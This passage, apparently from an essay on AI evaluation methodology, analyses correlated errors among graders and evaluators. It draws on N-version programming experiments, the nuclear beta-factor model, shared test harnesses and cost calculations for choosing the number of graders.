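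With three or more evaluators, as in the example of the twenty unfit systems, the correlation isn't enough. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly pass 100 of 1,000 unfit systems, and every pair wrongly passes 30 of the same ones. The correlation is 0.22 for every pair, and the three are worth 2.1 evaluators. Two quite different situations fit these facts:

| | The same 30 systems fool all three | A different 30 fool each pair |
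|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passed by all three | 30 | 0 |
| Wrongly passed by at least two | 30 | 90 |

A certifier that requires all three passes is much safer in the right-hand case than in the left-hand one, and the reverse is true for a certifier that requires two out of three. Nobody could tell which case applies from the average correlation, or even from the whole table of pairwise correlations.

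Chen measured how far off such a calculation can be. All 67 AI models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, too low by a factor of about 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4), and the shortfall grew as Chen added AI models. It would be worth checking the 17 questions by hand, since there are so few and a wrong answer key also makes every model fail. Chen's first rule for extracting answers had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

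The format of the test mattered too. When 79 science questions offered answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, all the models failed the same ten questions. The difference is partly because a large group of models will usually include one that guesses the right option.

To learn how often all its graders fail together, an evaluator should count those failures in a labelled sample. A sample of 300 known-wrong outputs can rule out a 1% false-pass rate for a whole panel, just as it can for one grader.

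### Programs that people wrote independently

Software engineers argued about redundancy in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs fail independently, a majority is very unlikely to fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

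Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 joint failures would be expected, a tenth of the number observed. Some of the shared mistakes were geometric, such as checking whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities and in the one by the most experienced real-time programmer.

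Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that there were too few acceptance tests, and that the programs were too small. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates existed, and that the critics had never tested for independence. Researchers in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs did test for independence, and they also rejected it.

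The reply also contains the best evidence that voting helps. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 18 times less often than a single program. By my calculation, groups of independent programs would have failed on about one input in a million, so the real groups failed about 40 times as often as independence would predict. This gap is a good reason not to multiply error rates together, but second opinions can still reduce failures.

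Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Independence is easier to test in AI evaluators because they fail often enough for a few hundred labelled items to show how their errors overlap.

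### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers needed a way to calculate with shared failures, since a plant may have two pumps that the same flood can disable. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1989), in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, wrote a guide to the subject for the US nuclear regulator. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant components at once. If each component fails with probability $q$, the chance that all $k$ fail is approximately

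$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + [(1-\beta)q]^k$$

Suppose two AI evaluators each wrongly pass 5% of unfit systems, and a certificate requires a pass from both. They use different graders but share some test items, and those items cause a fifth of each evaluator's wrong passes, so $\beta=0.2$. Both evaluators then pass $0.2 \times 5\% = 1\%$ of unfit systems because of the shared items, and another $0.04^2 = 0.16\%$ because their separate errors happen to coincide. The total of 1.16% is far lower than the 5% for one evaluator alone, but well above the 0.25% expected if all their errors were independent.

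Suppose also that one in ten submitted systems is unfit and that certifying an unfit one causes \$10 million of harm.

| Change | Unfit systems certified | Harm avoided per submitted system |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second evaluator | 5% → 1.16% | \$38,400 |
| Add a third | 1.16% → 1.006% | \$1,540 |
| Add a fourth | 1.006% → 1.0003% | \$60 |
| Keep two, but halve $\beta$ | 1.16% → 0.70% | \$4,600 |

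A second evaluator is well worth buying at most prices. After that, replacing half of the shared items is worth three times as much as adding a third evaluator. The third might not be worth having even if it were free. If each evaluator independently fails 5% of fit systems by mistake, adding a third would wrongly reject another 4% of all submissions. At \$100,000 per rejection, that costs about \$4,100 per submitted system, which is more than the harm it avoids.

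The model's weakness is that it assumes a shared cause disables every evaluator. With three or more evaluators, a fault may affect only two of them. Engineers have extended the model to give each number of joint failures its own probability. The model also requires an estimate of $\beta$. Power plants rely on years of operating records for this, while people evaluating AI can get a first estimate by running known-wrong outputs through both evaluators.

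### One harness or several

A separate harness for each laboratory would lower $\beta$ but bring back the problem of comparing scores across harnesses. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) avoided this problem by running ten models on data-science tasks in a single harness.

Sharing a harness also makes faults easier to find and fix. If 100 laboratories use one harness and each has a 1% chance per month of noticing a certain fault, there is about a 63% chance that at least one notices it within a month. If the laboratories are split evenly among ten harnesses, the chance that someone notices a fault in any given harness falls to about 10%. A fix to the shared harness can also correct every laboratory's scores, and it doesn't require ten sets of maintainers.

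Sharing a harness becomes dangerous when nobody checks it against anything else. The traditional objection to writing a second version was cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), $N$ versions of a program cost about $N$ times as much as one, but language models have made writing programs much cheaper. A developer could now have an AI model write a second harness from the benchmark's documentation. If the same model also wrote the first, however, I would expect some of the same mistakes in both.

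The two harnesses also need a common specification, or they will measure different things, as three versions of MMLU did. But the specification can be too detailed. Knight and Leveson complained that their critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A harness specification should therefore define what counts as a correct answer and let each team write its own code for extracting answers.

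The second harness can run a random sample of items instead of the full set. If a fault changes the verdict on a share $f$ of items, a random sample of $n$ items will include at least one affected item with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For a fault that affects 2% of items, 150 items give a 95% chance. The sample should cover many models, because a fault like the GSM8K colon hardly affects some of them. Someone has to investigate each disagreement. Comparing the harnesses won't reveal errors in an answer key that both use.

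For most purposes, I think one main harness should produce all the published scores and a separately written one should recheck a sample of them. This keeps the scores comparable and costs much less than running everything twice. A certificate with serious consequences justifies a complete second evaluation, preferably with different test items as well as different code.

### Choosing the number of graders

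When an evaluator averages scores instead of requiring every grader to pass a system, the best number of graders depends on stakes, correlation and cost. Suppose the harm from an error grows with its square. Let $S$ be the expected harm per decision with one grader, and $c$ the cost of each grader. The expected total cost with $k$ graders is

$$S\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right) + ck$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

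$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-r)}{c}}$$

If $S$ is \$1,000, $c$ is \$10 and $r$ is 0.4, then $k^*$ is 7.7, and eight graders are slightly better than seven. Eight graders reduce the expected harm to \$475. Adding more similar graders cannot reduce it below the shared part, $Sr$, which is \$400.

If the stakes are 100 times higher, $k^*$ rises only tenfold, to 77, and the shared part rises to \$40,000. High stakes therefore justify using more graders, but they justify using a different kind of evaluator much more strongly. Low grading costs also favor a different kind of evaluator. The 267,246 judgments in *SynthAVE* cost \$290.50, about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, an evaluator can afford enough graders to approach the ceiling of $1/r$ and should spend the rest of its money on raising that ceiling.

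To see what a different evaluator is worth, take the panel of eight, whose average error has variance $V_1 = 0.475$ if a single grader's is 1. Add an evaluator with error variance $V_2$ and covariance $C$ with the panel's error. With the best weights, the combined variance is

$$\frac{V_1V_2 - C^2}{V_1+V_2-2C}$$

| Addition to the panel of eight | Combined variance | Harm avoided per decision |
|---|---|---|
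| A ninth similar grader | 0.467 | \$8 |
| An equally accurate evaluator, correlation of 0.2 with each grader | 0.405 | \$70 |
| An independent evaluator with twice the variance | 0.384 | \$91 |
| An independent, equally accurate evaluator | 0.322 | \$153 |

Adding a ninth grader to the panel costs \$10 and avoids \$8 of harm. An independent evaluator is worth up to \$153, even though it is no more accurate than the existing graders, and one with twice the variance is worth up to \$91. For code, the independent evaluator might be a person who reads the patch, or a set of tests written separately from the ones the panel sees. A model from another company may not be independent enough, because Claude's errors were highly correlated with Gemini's.

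Reference items are the better purchase when all the graders may be too generous or too strict by a similar amount. Suppose every grader on the panel scores too high by half a standard deviation of its error. This bias adds \$250 of expected harm per decision but doesn't affect $r$. If experts grade a reference set of 100 typical outputs for \$5,000, the evaluator can estimate the bias and subtract it, which reduces that harm to about \$5 per decision. The reference set pays for itself after 21 decisions and remains useful until the outputs or the graders change.

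Recalibrating models on questions with known answers removes only their average error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did this, the overall bias disappeared, but the models still shared errors on particular questions. To reduce those errors, an evaluator needs independent judgments of the outputs it is grading, starting with the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.
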